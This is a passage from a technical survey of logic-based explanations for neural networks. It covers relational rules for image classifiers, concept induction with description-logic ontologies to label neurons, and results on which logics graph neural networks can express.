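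A typical rule is "Face, if concept 357 is above concept 407". The numbers refer to neurons, so nobody can understand the rule until someone has looked at example images and named the two neurons. Such rules use single neurons as words to describe the classifier's output.

Aleph's rules agreed with the classifiers on at least 98.6% of pictures in every experiment. However, Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules for training and test pictures, and they seem to have measured agreement on the same pictures Aleph had learned from. Aleph also keeps a positive example as a special case if no rule covers it, so near-perfect agreement is unsurprising.

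The rules for the artificial faces were also far more fragmented than those of Rabold and colleagues. On the training pictures, they used 44 neurons, and the broadest rule covered only 44 of the 257 pictures the network had accepted as faces. A second ILP program, Popper, found rules for the same pictures with only three neurons, but their agreement with the network was 87%.

### Removing concepts from the network

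Agreement doesn't show that a classifier uses the concepts in a rule, so Finzel and colleagues also switched off neurons in the classifiers. They began with the neurons left out of the facts because their relevance was too low. They then switched off the neurons in the rules as well and measured how much further performance fell. The table gives the F1-score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

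| Task | Neurons in the rules | F1 without the irrelevant neurons | F1 without the rule neurons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct faces, training pictures | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Correct faces, test pictures | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female faces, test pictures | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Male faces, test pictures | 6 | 0.871 | 0.867 |
| Teapots as opposed to vases, training pictures | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
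| Cancerous tissue, test pictures | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

For the artificial faces, the classifier stopped working. The damaged network scored about 0.667 on test pictures, which is what a program that accepted every picture as a face would score. The score dropped moderately for female faces and very little or not at all in the other tasks. Finzel and colleagues conclude that the results strongly, though not perfectly, support the importance of the rule concepts.

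A comparison with other neurons would have made the test more convincing. More than 300 relevant neurons appeared in the facts about the artificial faces but not in the rules, and switching off 44 of those at random might have done just as much damage. In the teapot task, the classifier evidently had enough other neurons to rely on.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of concepts whose change is enough to alter the prediction. Checking this takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. The definition covers the presence or absence of concepts, but not the relations between them.

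### Relations or concepts alone

CoReX has no corresponding test for relations. Switching off a neuron removes its concept along with every relation the concept takes part in, so we can't tell from the drop in performance which of them mattered. Finzel and colleagues did forbid certain conditions in the rules. In one case, a rule included an artefact at the border of a picture. When they excluded the artefact, Aleph found other rules that covered all the earlier examples except that picture. This changed the explanation but not the classifier.

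They also argue that relations contribute to the classifiers' performance, partly because some rules combine an important concept with a less relevant one. But they report no rules that use only concepts, which would show how much the relations add.

Some of the learned rules suggest that spatial relations may not add much. For female faces, the most typical group of pictures shared "eyes above a smiling mouth". Nearly every upright face has its eyes above its mouth, so the smile probably separates the classes. For cancerous tissue, one rule required only that the picture contain concept 110, and it covered 197 of the 250 positive training pictures. The best relational rule covered 213. A spout alone would rule out most vases, and Finzel and colleagues note that "the spout is right of the handle" describes only teapots that face right. They also say that the field needs more datasets in which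 the class depends on how the parts are arranged.

A direct test would move the parts of an image without otherwise changing them. If a rule requires the nose to be above the mouth, swapping the two should change the classifier's output, but moving both to the left should not.

Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird experts to rank explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbalized rules to either alone. The experts agreed moderately with each other about sparrows (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about blackbirds (0.18). The study measured preference, so it doesn't show whether the rules helped anyone predict what the classifier would do.

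### More to search and more to track

A program can check a propositional formula at a pixel by looking up the pixel's labels, but to check a rule with variables, it has to search for a way to assign parts to the variables that satisfies the whole rule. With three variables and the four parts of a face, there are 4³ = 64 possible assignments. With 500 concepts per picture, as in some of the CoReX experiments, there are 125 million, though a good program can skip most of them.

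Spatial relations also create many more candidate rules. CoReX provides about two dozen relations between pairs of concepts, including directions, overlap, containment and closeness. With 500 concepts, there are about six million possible conditions such as "concept X is above concept Y", compared with 500 of the form "contains concept X". The programs chose among them using a few hundred pictures, so some rules may well fit the pictures by chance.

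Readers have to keep track of the variables too. In the face rule, a reader who overlooks that both conditions use the same A will think the rule means that some nose is above a mouth and that something is above some nose. This makes no difference when each picture has one nose, but it would matter in a rule about the windows of a building.

### Who chooses the relations

A rule can use only the relations someone has defined, and the definitions affect what the program finds. The rule for AlexNet requires one part to be both above the nose and to the left of it, which is possible only because Rabold and colleagues let the directions overlap. If they had allowed only one direction for each pair of parts, the program would have needed a different rule. None of their relations could express "within reach of".

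Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, takes candidate relations from a knowledge graph, a large collection of general facts, and tries to identify which of them a network is likely to have learned. This adds relations that can't be derived from coordinates. But because the facts are general, a relation between two concepts may not hold between the objects in a given picture.

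*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) includes a task that represents each image as a list of objects with their properties, such as a large brown dog, and a list of actions with their participants, such as a dog playing with a cat. The aim is to find a rule that fits all the positive images and none of the negative ones. Actions are a useful addition to spatial relations such as "above" and "left of". But the format identifies participants only by name, so if an image contains a brown dog and a white dog, the list doesn't show which one is playing. Variables that refer to particular objects avoid this problem.

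*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) learns first-order rules that classify images, without needing labels for the objects in them. It groups the representations of objects into clusters, learns rules over the clusters, and then works out what the invented concepts mean. It does not explain an existing classifier, and it leaves rules with spatial information to future work.

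### Errors in locating the parts

Every relation depends on knowing where the parts are. The masks that Rabold and colleagues obtained from the networks' activations matched the true positions only roughly, with IoU values above 0.22 but mostly not far above it. These masks were accurate enough for the artificial faces, because the parts are far apart and the rules need only the middle of each mask.

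Natural pictures would be harder. The method assumes exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, and each concept should be about the same size in every picture. If it mistakes a shadow on the forehead for the mouth, the list of facts will place the mouth above the nose, and no later step can correct this. Even a method that locates each part correctly in 95% of pictures will locate all three parts of a rule correctly in only 86%, if the errors are independent. When the rule and the classifier disagree, either the rule or the facts may be wrong.

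A network may also represent only the positions of an image's parts, and not the relation that someone could work out from them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tested this by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of models that process both images and text. One relation was between the positions of a vehicle's active and inactive blinkers. Probes given activations averaged over the whole image did no better than chance on it anywhere in the part of the model that processes images. On a second spatial relation, the best model reached about 76% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, but only at short distances. Probes that could use the spatial layout of the activations recovered this second relation almost perfectly.

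The method computes the relation from the layout of the activations, so a rule with top_of may be accurate even if no neuron in the layer responds to one thing being above another. The network may compute the relation in a later layer or not at all.

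## Description-logic labels from an ontology

Description logic builds descriptions from classes and roles, which are relations between things. It can express that an image contains a brown horse, which AND, OR and NOT alone can't, without using the variables that make relational rules slow to check.

### Classes and roles

A class is a set of things, such as Horse or Image. A role is a set of pairs. For example, the role "contains" links each image to the objects in it. The table shows how operators build new classes.

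| Expression | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Horse ⊓ Brown | things that are horses and are brown |
| Horse ⊔ Donkey | things that are horses or donkeys |
| ¬Horse | everything that isn't a horse |
| ∃contains.Horse | things that contain at least one horse ("some") |
| ∀contains.Horse | things that contain nothing but horses ("only") |

One expression can contain another. An image with a brown horse is

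Image ⊓ ∃contains.(Horse ⊓ Brown).

The brackets in ∃contains.(Horse ⊓ Brown) require the same thing to be both a horse and brown. Without them, Image ⊓ ∃contains.Horse ⊓ ∃contains.Brown covers any image with a horse and something brown, even if the horse is white. The "only" expression ∀contains.Horse also covers an image that contains nothing, because it means the same as ¬∃contains.¬Horse, or "contains nothing that isn't a horse".

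An ontology combines general statements with facts about individual things. The general statement Horse ⊑ Animal means that every horse is an animal. A program called a reasoner can combine this with the facts that picture 7 contains object 3 and that object 3 is a horse, and derive that picture 7 contains an animal.

Reasoners normally treat a missing fact as unknown, not as false. If the ontology lists no dog in picture 7, the reasoner can't conclude that there is no dog. Descriptions with ¬ or ∀ therefore need either explicit negative facts or an assumption that everything unlisted is false. Propositional formulas over pixels always make that assumption, so a pixel without the label "blue" counts as not blue.

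### A light logic and a richer one

Reasoning takes more computation as a logic gains operators. EL, one of the lightest description logics, has conjunction (⊓), "some" (∃) and a class called Thing that covers everything. ALC has all the operators in the table. EL can express the brown horse, but "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" needs the ⊔ and ¬ of ALC. An EL description that is true of an image stays true when anything is added to the image, so EL can describe what triggers a neuron but not what suppresses it.

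In return, reasoning in EL is fast. A program can add consequences one at a time until nothing new follows. An ontology with n class names has at most n² subclass relations between names, and finding them all takes polynomial time. In ALC, a program may have to consider separate cases. If an object is a horse or a donkey and nothing settles which, the program has to work through both possibilities, and 20 such choices can combine in about a million ways. With arbitrary subclass statements, reasoning in ALC takes exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can reduce this to polynomial time. Practical reasoners often do much better than the worst case, but a search for the best description has to check many candidates, so the time each check takes still matters.

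### General labels from a hierarchy

An ontology can provide labels that annotators never used, even if it contains only subclass statements. Suppose a neuron fires on pictures of armchairs, stools and benches, and the annotators used only those three words. A propositional formula has to list all three. If the ontology states that each is a subclass of Seat, a reasoner can conclude that all these pictures contain a seat, and "seat" becomes a candidate label.

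A general label such as "seat" is shorter than a list of specific ones and makes a stronger prediction. If the ontology lists pews as seats, "seat" covers a picture of a church pew, which "armchair OR stool OR bench" misses. Mu and Andreas's formula for unit 106 named eight kinds of sports ground, which takes about 80 bits with a vocabulary of 1,105 concepts. A single class for sports grounds takes about 21 bits even with a vocabulary of 2 million. The formula also excluded football fields, which would still require negation.

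A hierarchy of this kind can only replace a thing's class with a broader one. It connects bread to food but not to bakeries, because bread isn't a kind of bakery. Inferring a scene from its objects would require the ontology to include a statement with a role, for example that a room containing bread ovens and a shop counter is a bakery.

### Concept induction

Concept induction is the search for a class expression that separates two sets of examples. Its inputs are a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and an ontology K that includes facts about all of them. Writing K ⊨ E(x) for "K implies that E is true of x", the ideal result is an expression E such that

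K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N.

A negative example thus counts as excluded if K doesn't imply that E is true of it, even if K doesn't imply that E is false of it either. If no expression separates the sets perfectly, the search returns approximations.

In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied this to single neurons. The positive examples are images that activate a neuron, and the negative examples are images that do not. They used a ResNet50V2 trained on ADE20K to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers, and examined the 64 neurons in the dense layer just before the output. Each neuron has one activation per image, so its label describes the whole image.

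The background knowledge is a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), an image connects to the hierarchy only through the objects that annotators marked in it. If the annotations list a door, the image contains an instance of the Wikipedia class "door", provided the two names match exactly. The method ignores object outlines and the scene label.

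In the first paper, Dalal and colleagues took the 50 best expressions for a neuron and reduced them to a list of distinct words. For neuron 5, the list included arm, back, cabinet, ceiling, chair, floor, lamp and window, which could describe almost any furnished room. Later versions of the method use only the best expression and separate positive and negative images more sharply. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) gives neuron 1 as an example. The neuron's highest activation on 1,370 images was 10.90. Images with at least 80% of that (8.72) are positive, those with at most 20% (2.18) are negative, and the search excludes the rest. The best expression for neuron 1 was "cross_walk".

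### Why coverage is a weak guide

The search ranks expressions by coverage, the share of examples that an expression classifies correctly:

coverage(E) = (positives that E covers + negatives that E excludes) / |P ∪ N|.

Unlike IoU, this measure can give a high score to an expression that matches no images when most images are negative. If 10 images are positive and 990 are negative, an expression that is true of no image has a coverage of 0.99, because it gets every negative right, but an IoU of 0. Any description of a few rare objects has almost as high a coverage.

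The published scores are consistent with this worry. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that brings the earlier work together, reports coverage above 0.96 for all 50 of its labels. The label "Paper_towels ⊓ jar" has a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images found for it activated the neuron. Fewer than half of the 16 labels with coverage of 0.998 or more passed the article's main test on new images, and the share was about the same among the other 34.

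Small differences in coverage also determine which label a reader sees. For neuron 1, "cross_walk" scored 0.994 and "bushes, bush" scored 0.993. About 48% of new pictures of bushes activated the neuron, so the second label may describe part of its behaviour.

### Tests on new pictures

Dalal and colleagues test each label on pictures they did not use to find it. They enter the label in Google Images and download up to 200 results. For a label with two names, they require results for both. They test the neuron on 80% of the pictures and count the label as confirmed if the neuron activates on at least 80% of those. Neuron 1 activated on 165 of 186 pictures (89%) for the label "cross_walk", compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels.

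By this criterion, they confirmed the labels of 20 of the 50 labeled neurons (40%). The other 14 neurons in the layer never activated on any image and so had no labels. They then used the remaining 20% of the pictures to check, with a Mann–Whitney test, whether a neuron is more active on pictures of its label than on pictures of other labels. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed at the 0.05 level.

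The first criterion is probably much weaker than it sounds, because any activation above 0 seems to have counted. According to the papers, "activates" means reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. But in the second set of pictures, 43 of 47 crosswalks counted as activating neuron 1, and the average activation over all 47 was only 4.17. If 43 of them had reached 8.72, the average would have been at least 7.98. The journal article also repeats most of the percentages in another table under the heading "above 0".

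On that reading, some neurons would pass with almost any label. Neuron 43 has the confirmed label "central_reservation", meaning the strip between the two sides of a highway. It activated on 96% of pictures of central reservations, but also on 85% of other pictures. The Mann–Whitney test is more informative here because it compares activation strength, and neuron 43 responded more strongly to central reservations (an average of 7.43 against 3.71).

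Neuron 0's label, "building", was the only confirmed label to fail the second test. The neuron activated on 89% of building pictures and 72% of the others. In the second set, its average activation was 2.08 for buildings and 1.81 for other things, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.0995). Knowing that a picture shows a building hardly helps to predict the neuron's activation, though the label isn't exactly false.

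The tests also depend on what an image search returns. Dalal and colleagues noticed in their first paper that searching for "edifice" returned pictures of a model of watch. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on a different network (InceptionV3) and dataset (SUN2012). They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. The method evidently works on more than one network. But six of the 32 neurons share the label "snowy_mountain", which is one of the ten categories the network learned to recognize. Such neurons are close to the output, so their labels may mostly reveal which category they support.

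### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

The journal article compares concept induction with two other ways of labeling the same neurons. CLIP-Dissect chose labels from the 20,000 most common English words. GPT-4 received the names of the objects in the positive images and in some of the negative ones, and had to name what set the positive images apart.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a label | Confirmed | Also passed the Mann–Whitney test | Distinct confirmed labels |
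|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 50 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, mainly because it produced the most distinct labels. But giving two neurons the same label isn't a fault if both respond to the same thing, and GPT-4 did better if the aim is to describe as many neurons as possible. GPT-4's count of 25 should probably be 26. The article gives one of its two failures a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, so 0.164 looks like a misprint.

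The labels for individual neurons show what the counts leave out. The last two columns give the share of pictures that activated the neuron.

| Neuron | Source | Label | Pictures of the label | Pictures of other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Concept induction | building | 89% | 72% |
| 0 | CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 55% | 59% |
| 0 | GPT-4 | Urban Landscape | 55% | 59% |
| 49 | Concept induction | footboard ⊓ chain | 89% | 67% |
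| 49 | CLIP-Dissect | bedroom | 96% | 56% |
| 49 | GPT-4 | Bedroom | 96% | 36% |

For neuron 0, no method found a label that clearly separates the pictures. For neuron 49, concept induction's label "footboard ⊓ chain" was confirmed and passed the Mann–Whitney test (p = 0.0049), but GPT-4's label "bedroom" describes the neuron better and is far easier to understand. The neuron's average activation was 3.8 for pictures of bedrooms and 0.7 for pictures of GPT-4's other labels, compared with 2.63 for footboards with chains and 1.67 for concept induction's other labels. The comparison is rough because the pictures for the other labels differ between methods, but the gap is large. Concept induction could hardly have found "bedroom", because the images connect to the hierarchy only through their objects, and a bed isn't a kind of bedroom.

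Dalal and colleagues also tested all 64 neurons together. For each concept, they trained a classifier to tell from the layer's activations whether a picture showed it. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 92% for the concepts from concept induction and from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4. This shows that the layer contains information about the concepts, but not that any particular neuron is labeled correctly.

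Dalal and colleagues also argue that concept induction is itself transparent, because users can trace each label back through explicit reasoning steps, which they can't do with the output of GPT-4 or CLIP-Dissect. This helps users check why the method chose a label, but it doesn't make the label more accurate. This transparency depends on having annotated objects in every image, which CLIP-Dissect doesn't require.

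### False alarms

A label that covers most of what activates a neuron can still be misleading if the neuron also activates on much else. Dalal and colleagues measured how often each neuron activates on pictures without the labelled concept, at several levels of activation. For example, neuron 62's activation exceeds 20% of its maximum on about 12% of pictures that show no buffet. They take this to mean that activation above that level indicates a buffet, with errors in at most about 12% of cases.

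That conclusion doesn't follow. The 12% is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron, not the share of activations that are mistaken. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet. The neuron activates on at most 84% of those, or about eight pictures, and on 12% of the other 990, or about 119. Around 94% of the activations would then be false alarms. How far one can trust an activation therefore depends on how common the concept is, as well as on the measured rate.

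Combining neurons reduces false alarms. Neuron 54, labelled "skyscraper", activates on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 70% of other pictures. Requiring four skyscraper neurons to activate together lowers these figures to 81% and 13%. This suggests that the layer represents skyscrapers with a group of neurons, and that describing each neuron separately misses part of this representation.

Dalal and colleagues checked the false-alarm rates on 1,050 ADE20K images, to which paid workers had added missing annotations. The rates were often lower than on the Google pictures, but the rate for "cross_walk" at 20% of the maximum activation rose from 7% to 16%.

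### How much of the logic the labels use

Of the 50 labels in the journal article, 17 are single names and 33 are two names joined by ⊓. None contains ⊔, ¬ or "only", and none shows a role. The labels are therefore less expressive than Mu and Andreas's formulas, which allow OR, NOT and more concepts. The ontology adds a larger vocabulary and the possibility of general classes, but general classes seem largely unused, since most labels are ordinary object names such as "soap_dispenser" and "night_table". The coverage measure may be part of the reason, because a broad class is more likely to cover some of the many negative images.

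A second name doesn't clearly improve a label. Dalal and colleagues confirmed 8 of the 17 single names and 12 of the 33 pairs. A pair could still be more precise, but showing that the chain affects neuron 49's activation would require testing the neuron on footboards without chains.

It is also unclear what a pair means. The search program's original output does have a role, as in this expression from the first paper:

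∃imageContains.(WN_Table ⊓ Bed).

Dalal and colleagues read the label as the presence of a table and a bed, but in description logic it requires a single object that is both. Their reading would need two restrictions, ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed. Later papers drop the role and write neuron 49's label as footboard(x) ∧ chain(x), which again requires one object x to be both a footboard and a chain. The tests use a third meaning, the pictures that Google returns for the two words. A reader will probably guess that the image contains both objects, although the notation was meant to make guessing unnecessary.

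### What roles would add

With roles, a label could distinguish a lamp above a table from a lamp beside it:

Image ⊓ ∃contains.(Lamp ⊓ ∃above.Table).

ADE20K has some of the necessary data, including the outlines of objects and their parts. In networks that process graphs, the links between nodes serve directly as the roles.

A semantic query retrieves everything in a knowledge base that meets a set of conditions, using variables for the things involved. For example, a query could retrieve every image x that contains a person y and a dog z, where y holds z and y looks at z. The person must then be looking at the same dog they are holding. The ALC expression Person ⊓ ∃holds.Dog ⊓ ∃looksAt.Dog can't guarantee this, because it also covers someone who holds one dog and looks at another. But evaluating a query with variables again requires searching for ways to assign objects to them.

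The labels make so little use of roles mainly because of scale. DL-Learner, an established program for concept induction, can search for expressions with roles and the other operators, but it calls a reasoner repeatedly during the search. Dalal and colleagues report in their first paper that one run can easily take over two hours, in a setting that needs thousands of runs. A thousand two-hour runs would take almost three months on one machine. Their 2024 paper adds that DL-Learner doesn't quite scale to background knowledge of this size.

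They therefore used ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), a heuristic program that searches a more restricted set of expressions and, by their account, runs 10 to 100 times faster. They also limited the background knowledge to a class hierarchy and used only the names of objects. Two million classes can form about 2 trillion pairs, though most classes match nothing in the images and a program can skip them. Each added role would multiply the number of possible expressions.

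### Measured properties at three depths

A smaller ontology makes the richer search practical. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced the names of objects with measured visual properties. They studied networks that classify pictures of crops, weeds and flowers. Earlier work had shown that such networks can sometimes identify the correct class from a small patch of background, so Dalal et al. wanted to know which properties of these patches the neurons respond to.

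They took 20 × 20 pixel patches from five positions in each image and computed 338 measurements per patch, grouped into families such as edges, texture and shape. They then divided each measurement's range into intervals and made each interval a class. A role connects the patch to its value. For example, Gabor filters measure striped patterns of a particular scale, and the role hasGaborFilters_Bin2 connects one patch to the value 0.1225, which belongs to the class for the interval from 0.105 to 0.150.

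Because each ontology covers only one family of measurements, the study could use DL-Learner, with a limit of 60 seconds per run and a setting that treats unlisted facts as false. The search included 50 neurons from each of three layers in four networks, for five datasets. The study then tested each expression on the held-out 30% of images. An expression counted as validated if the neuron was significantly more active on patches that satisfied it and the difference was at least medium-sized (a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33). That threshold corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, so validated expressions may still predict activation loosely.

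Of 105,000 combinations of neuron and feature family, 48,013 reached the statistical test, and 13,164 of those (27%) passed. Chance alone would produce at most about 2,400 significant results at the 0.05 level, so many of the associations must be real.

| Depth | Average share validated | Share validated for Tamura texture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 40% | 55% |
| Middle to deep | 27% | 47% |
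| Deep | 12% | 34% |

The overall decline is partly a result of the design. Dalal and colleagues used a language model to choose which families to test at each depth, and the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters, were tested only in the middle layers. The last column avoids this problem because it covers one family, which measures coarseness, contrast and directionality, at all three depths, and the share falls there too.

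Deep neurons aren't necessarily harder to describe in general. Bau and colleagues found that a vocabulary of mostly objects suited few neurons in an early layer, and here a vocabulary of textures fits the deeper layers poorly. Validation rates also didn't track how much the networks depended on background. Expressions were validated most often for sugarcane (41%), where that dependence was moderate, and least often for cassava (19%), where it was high.

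These expressions contain roles and sometimes negation, but the roles add little expressiveness. Each leads to a single value in a single interval, so an atomic label such as "this Gabor measurement is between 0.105 and 0.150" would mean the same. The expressions are also hard to read, since few people can picture a patch from such a number. Zernike moments, a family of measurements that describe shape, produced no usable labels, because all 7,759 runs that returned an expression returned Thing, which is true of everything.

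### Whether people find the concepts meaningful

Widmer and colleagues (2023) tested induced concepts on people, though not as labels for neurons. They used 45 pairs of image sets, each set containing eight ADE20K pictures of one kind of scene. Each explanation listed seven concepts meant to distinguish the first set from the second. According to Dalal and colleagues' summary, people found the lists from concept induction more meaningful than partly random lists, but less accurate than human-written lists. Participants preferred the human-written lists to the induced ones 87% of the time.

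In their journal article, Dalal and colleagues repeated this study with lists from GPT-4 in place of the partly random ones. Each of the 265 participants in the analysis saw 15 pairs of image sets and chose the more accurate of two lists at a time. They preferred the human list to the induced one in 83% of choices, the human list to GPT-4's in 69%, and GPT-4's list to the induced one in 63%.

The results varied considerably across the 45 pairs. In 12 of them, more participants chose the induced list than GPT-4's. GPT-4's list tended to lose when it included something unrelated, such as "Public Transport" for pictures of a beauty salon. The induced list beat the human one for only one pair, a poolroom and a driveway, by 58 votes to 30.

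For pictures of a bakery, the induced list included objects in the pictures but not the bakery itself. This is expected, since the hierarchy relates objects only to broader kinds of object. GPT-4 identified the scene from the same object names.

Participants could see the pictures while they judged the lists, so the study measured how well a list seemed to fit the pictures, not whether someone could use it to predict which new pictures belong to a set. The lists also contained no operators, so participants didn't have to interpret an expression such as "footboard ⊓ chain" or decide whether it refers to one object or two.

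## Relational descriptions of graph neural networks

Graphs are the clearest case for relational descriptions because a program can look up each relation in the input. The nodes and edges are atoms and bonds in a molecule, for example, or accounts and transfers in a payment network. To describe an image with relations, by contrast, a program first has to find the objects and work out how they are arranged, and it can get both wrong.

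A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, which at first records only the node's own properties, such as its colour. In every layer, each node collects its neighbours' lists, usually by adding them up, and combines the result with its own. In a common version, the new list for a node is

f(C × own list + A × sum of the neighbours' lists + b),

where C and A contain weights, b contains constants and f is a nonlinearity. After L layers, a node's list can reflect only nodes up to L steps away. A neuron is one position in the list, so it has an activation for every node.

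### Which properties a network can compute

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) identifies which node properties expressible in first-order logic a graph neural network can compute correctly on every possible graph. They are exactly the properties expressible in graded modal logic, which corresponds to the description logic ALCQ (ALC with counting). In this language, every node colour is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are "not φ", "φ and ψ", and "at least N neighbours satisfy φ".

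"Has at least two blue neighbours" is one such formula, and a single neuron can compute it. The neuron adds up the values for "blue" across a node's neighbours, subtracts 1, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is 1 for a node with at least two blue neighbours and 0 for any other node. Barceló and colleagues' general construction works the same way, with one position in the list for each part of the formula. A formula about neighbours of neighbours requires a second layer.

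The language cannot express the property "is red, and the graph contains a green node somewhere". To prove that no network can compute it either, Barceló and colleagues take a network with L layers and a chain of L + 2 red nodes. Changing the last node to green makes the property true of the first node. But the last node is L + 1 steps away and L layers only carry information L steps, so the network's answer for the first node stays the same. Adding layers wouldn't help, because the green node may not be connected to the red one.

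Message-passing graph neural networks cannot detect some properties that concern only a node's immediate surroundings. One is "has two neighbours that are linked to each other", which a first-order rule can express with three variables. Suppose six red nodes form either one ring or two separate triangles. Every node has two red neighbours in both graphs, so each layer gives all the nodes the same values, and the network can't distinguish the two graphs. First-order rules can therefore describe behaviour that no neuron in such a network could have.

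### What this implies for a description language

The theorem is about a network's final yes-or-no answer for a node, but it also covers single neurons, because whether an activation exceeds a fixed threshold is also a yes-or-no answer. If a first-order formula describes exactly where a neuron fires, an ALCQ expression does too. This is a good reason to choose ALCQ over a richer first-order language, but it doesn't guarantee that ALCQ can describe every neuron.

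One reason is that networks can compute properties outside first-order logic. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another, and *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives "more p-neighbours than q-neighbours". A neuron can compute the second with a weight of 1 for p and −1 for q, but ALCQ can compare a count only with a fixed number. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adds such comparisons to the logic, such as #p − #q ≥ 1, and shows how to turn any formula of the new language into a network. These comparisons resemble the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng, with a threshold added.

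The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the formula, so an exact description may exist but be far too long to read. Barceló and colleagues left extracting formulas from trained networks to future work. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) also leaves this to future work, along with finding tight limits on formula size.

Even if some network can compute a property, training may not produce one that does. Barceló and colleagues tested this with networks that have a global readout, where each layer also adds up the lists of all nodes in the graph. They proved that such networks can compute every property in C2, first-order logic with counting but only two variables. A one-layer readout network learned "is red, and the graph contains a blue node" perfectly, while a standard seven-layer network reached only 89% on chains, where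 always answering "no" would have scored about 80%. But on a property with three nested counting conditions, which is also in C2, the best readout network reached only 82% even on its training graphs.

Evidence from planning is more encouraging. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) trained networks to predict how many steps remain to a goal. For example, to clear a block that has n others on top of it, a robot needs 2n steps, plus one if it is already holding a block. The networks learned optimal policies for tasks where C2 could express the necessary features, but not for tasks that required three variables. The learned features also corresponded closely to the logical ones.

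### How the language depends on the network

Different kinds of graph neural network match different languages, and the table lists the main results. For the monotonic networks, the match covers everything the network can compute, not only first-order properties.

| Network | Matching language | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | graded modal logic (ALCQ) | AND, OR, NOT, counting neighbours |
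| Monotonic | existential-positive graded modal logic (ELUQ) | AND, OR, counting neighbours |
| Monotonic, with the maximum instead of the sum | existential-positive modal logic | AND, OR, "some neighbour" |
| With the average instead of the sum (under certain assumptions) | alternation-free modal logic | "some neighbour" and "all neighbours", but not mixed |
| With global readout, on graphs where the number of neighbours is limited | graded modal logic with global counting | also counting nodes anywhere in the graph |

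The two results on monotonic networks come from Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*. A network is monotonic if larger inputs never lead to smaller outputs, for example because none of its weights are negative. Adding nodes, edges or properties to a graph then never changes a "yes" to a "no". Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that this behaviour corresponds exactly to a language without negation.

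Counting is unnecessary if merging nodes also never changes a "yes" to a "no". Suppose every node has the value 1, and a network adds a node's value to those of its neighbours and answers "yes" if the total is at least 3. A node with two neighbours gets a "yes", but merging the neighbours reduces the total to 2 and changes the answer to "no". If the network took the maximum over the neighbours instead of the sum, merging them would make no difference. If it took the average, adding a neighbour could change a "yes" to a "no" even without negative weights. For example, a node whose only neighbour has the value 1 has an average of 1, but adding a neighbour with the value 0 lowers the average to 0.5.

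These theorems help to decide when a simple language such as EL, which has only AND and "some", is enough. In a formula built from "some", AND and OR, every OR can be moved to the outside. For example, "linked to an A or a B" means the same as "linked to an A, or linked to a B". A list of EL expressions joined by OR can therefore exactly describe a monotonic network that aggregates by taking the maximum, though the list may be long. Ordinary training also produces negative weights, so this guarantee doesn't apply to most networks.

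For the last row of the table, Barceló and colleagues had asked whether C2 covers every first-order property that readout networks can compute. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved that it doesn't in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*. In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, Funk and Kojelis (2026) found two restrictions under which the matching language is graded modal logic with global counting, one on how the network aggregates neighbours and the other on how many neighbours a node may have. Molecules meet the second restriction because an atom can form only a few bonds. The row for averages comes from *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025), which also shows that these networks can't express all of ordinary modal logic, even though that logic has no counting.

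### Explaining a network with EL

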